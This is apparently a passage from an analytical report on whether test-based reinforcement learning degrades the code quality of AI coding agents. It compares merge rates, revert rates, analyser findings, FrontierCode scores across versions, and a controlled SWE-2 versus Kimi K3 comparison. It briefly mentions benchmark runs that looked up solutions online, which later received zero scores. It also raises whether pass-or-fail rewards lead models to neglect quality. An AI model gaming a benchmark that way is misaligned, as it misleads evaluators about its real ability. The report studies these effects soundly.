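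The gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate can widen because newer models pass more tests, even if their passing code is no worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted merge rate was about 57% of the test pass rate. If it had been exactly 57% for every model, the gap would have been 14 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 29 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On that assumption, a line fitted through all five models has the gap widening by about 12 points a year, slightly more than the 9.6 that METR measured. The same calculation with unadjusted merge rates gives about 18 points a year, compared with 15.5 observed. The study therefore gives no sign that maintainers would accept a smaller share of the passing patches from newer models.

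The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches are more informative about quality. They could reject a patch because it failed to fix the issue, broke other code, or had poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely rose, but many more patches passed the tests and were rejected only for code quality. Counting quality complaints would therefore have made Claude Opus 4 look worse, even though it had fixed a more serious problem. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality.

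This is the opposite of the claimed decline, at least for one company's models over about four months. GPT-5, released between those two Claude models, was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. The difference between developers may come from their rewards, their data or the instructions that suited each model, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer. The human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, so the models had little opportunity to damage a project's structure.

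### Merged code from five agents

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied what happened to agents' code after real projects accepted it. The study covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the rest in projects that also received agents' work. Kraishan followed the merged changes for 90 days and counted a change as reverted if a commit whose message described a revert touched the file that the change had altered most.

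| Author | Pull requests | Share merged | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's somewhat more often than people's. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the rate for people. The measure could count a revert of someone else's change to the same file, and it misses cases where a programmer rewrote the code without reverting it.

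Kraishan's measures of the code itself were also mixed. Codex added fewer to-do markers and overlong lines than people did. Claude Code's changes were the most complex, with a median of four levels of nesting compared with three for every other group, but they were also about eight times as large as the other groups' typical change. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code usually added comments, while the median change by Codex, Devin or a person contained none. Comments are a matter of taste as much as quality, so these figures are not a ranking of the agents.

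The five agents' code was therefore not clearly worse than people's on these measures, but the comparison has strong selection effects. Users chose which tasks to give each agent and may have picked well-defined ones. Depending on the agent, reviewers rejected or left unmerged 17% to 57% of pull requests, so the worst code probably never entered the 90-day follow-up. The measures examine only added lines, so they cannot detect a function that duplicates one elsewhere in the project. Kraishan also compares products in one period, not successive models, and the data do not identify the models each product used, which changed over time.

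Another study that Kadam cites points the other way. It compared GitHub projects that adopted the Cursor editor with projects that did not, and found that adoption was followed by a lasting rise in analyser warnings and code complexity, and a large but temporary rise in development speed. Both results can be true, because individual changes may be no worse than before while the project becomes more complex by accepting more of them.

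### Thirteen models in October 2026

Kadam's comparison covers thirteen much newer models, both commercial and open, all run through the same tests and analysers. More capable models had fewer maintainability issues, with a correlation of −0.96. Security also improved with capability, but efficiency did not.

The most capable models have probably had the most training on test rewards, yet their code had the fewest issues, which is hard to reconcile with a simple decline in quality. But they probably also have the most parameters, the best-filtered data and the most complex mixtures of rewards. If test rewards lowered quality slightly and these other factors raised it by more, the correlation would look the same.

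The result also depends on which issues an analyser counts. When training reduced such issues in Kadam's Gemma 4 experiment, readers noticed little difference. Fewer issues may therefore mean that stronger models follow conventions more closely, but that their code has improved less in how easy it is to change. That would fit the results on SlopCodeBench, where the newest models' code still erodes.

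Efficiency fits the claim that pass-or-fail rewards lead models to neglect code quality, since a time limit gives them little reason to write faster code once their programs pass. Kadam's finding that security improves with capability is less reassuring than it seems, because the improvement may have started from a low level. On SusVibes, a benchmark built from real repositories, leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten tasks.

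### FrontierCode's scores and versions

FrontierCode measures something closer to what maintainers want. The original version, published by Lu and colleagues in June 2026, divides the criteria for each task into blockers and non-blockers. A maintainer would refuse a patch that fails a blocker. Blockers include correct behaviour, and can also cover performance and whether the patch changes unrelated files. Non-blockers cover qualities such as style, type safety and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other patch scores the weighted share of criteria that it meets.

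Some of the checks address weaknesses of ordinary tests. The grader runs the model's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail if they test the change. A language model adapts the hidden tests to fit the submitted patch before the grader runs them, so that models aren't penalized for choosing their own function names. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at each level of reasoning effort and reported the average at its best level.

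The benchmark originally had 150 tasks. The 100 hardest formed a subset called Main, and the 50 hardest formed a subset called Diamond. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026, with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 37% on the full set, 16% on Main and 3.8% on Diamond.

Cognition has since changed the benchmark twice. According to Epoch AI, version 1.1 gives 0 to any run that looked up the solution online. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduced tasks from 55% more repositories, with 43% more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. The new criteria put more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place.

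| Model | Version 1.1, Main | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

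The same models scored 9 to 27 points lower on the new version, so scores from different versions cannot be combined into a trend. Comparing Claude Opus 4.8's 34.3% from June with Claude Opus 5.5's 45.5% from October would probably understate the improvement, because version 2.0 is harder than version 1.1. Even human code often falls short of the new standard, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the code the project originally merged.

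Within version 1.1, later models mostly scored higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.5% and the later GPT-6 Astra 53.3%, and Cognition's models rose from 42.0% to 50.0%. Grok did not improve, with 48.0% for version 4.6 and 47.6% for 4.7. The scores show no steady decline, but they combine quality with correctness. If a model clears every blocker on 40% of tasks and averages 85% on the criteria for those tasks, it scores 34%. If the next model clears them on 60% of tasks with the same average, it scores 51%, although its acceptable patches are no better written. The total could also rise while quality fell slightly.

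### One base model before and after more training

SWE-2 and Kimi K3 come closer to a controlled comparison than any other pair in the table. Cognition built SWE-2 by giving K3 further reinforcement learning, so the two share their size and pretraining data. Cognition describes the reward for SWE-2 as

$$R=S-\lambda_e C$$

where *S* is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, *C* is the cost of the attempt and $\lambda_e$ sets the strength of the penalty for each level of reasoning effort. Two successful attempts therefore no longer tie, because the cheaper one earns more.

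After this training, SWE-2 scored 5.8 points higher on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 points higher on FrontierCode 2.0. On Terminal-Bench, which grades command-line tasks by running tests, it gained 4.5 points on version 2.1 and 5.8 on version 4. The gains are about the same size on both benchmarks, although only FrontierCode checks quality. We would expect this if the training mainly improved correctness and left the quality of acceptable patches roughly unchanged. A large fall in quality would have reduced the gain on FrontierCode, where poor design can block a patch.

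SWE-2 does not show what test rewards alone would do. If *S* includes rubric checks, as Cognition's training for SWE-1.5 did, the reward covered some of the same qualities as the benchmark. The cost penalty could also have discouraged sprawling edits. K3 had already had extensive reinforcement learning on coding tasks, so both models would share any decline from the early stages of that training. Cognition also both runs the benchmark and sells SWE-2, although SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight models when Cognition made the benchmark harder. K3 lost just as many points, so the drop probably reflects a weakness on larger tasks that SWE-2 inherited from K3, not training aimed at version 1.1.

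The openly available coding agent DeepSWE-Preview allows a simpler comparison. Together AI reports that the developers trained it from Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning, on 4,500 real software tasks over six days. Researchers can run both models on the same repository tasks and compare the code on those that both solve. The published results on SWE-bench Verified show only which patches passed the tests.
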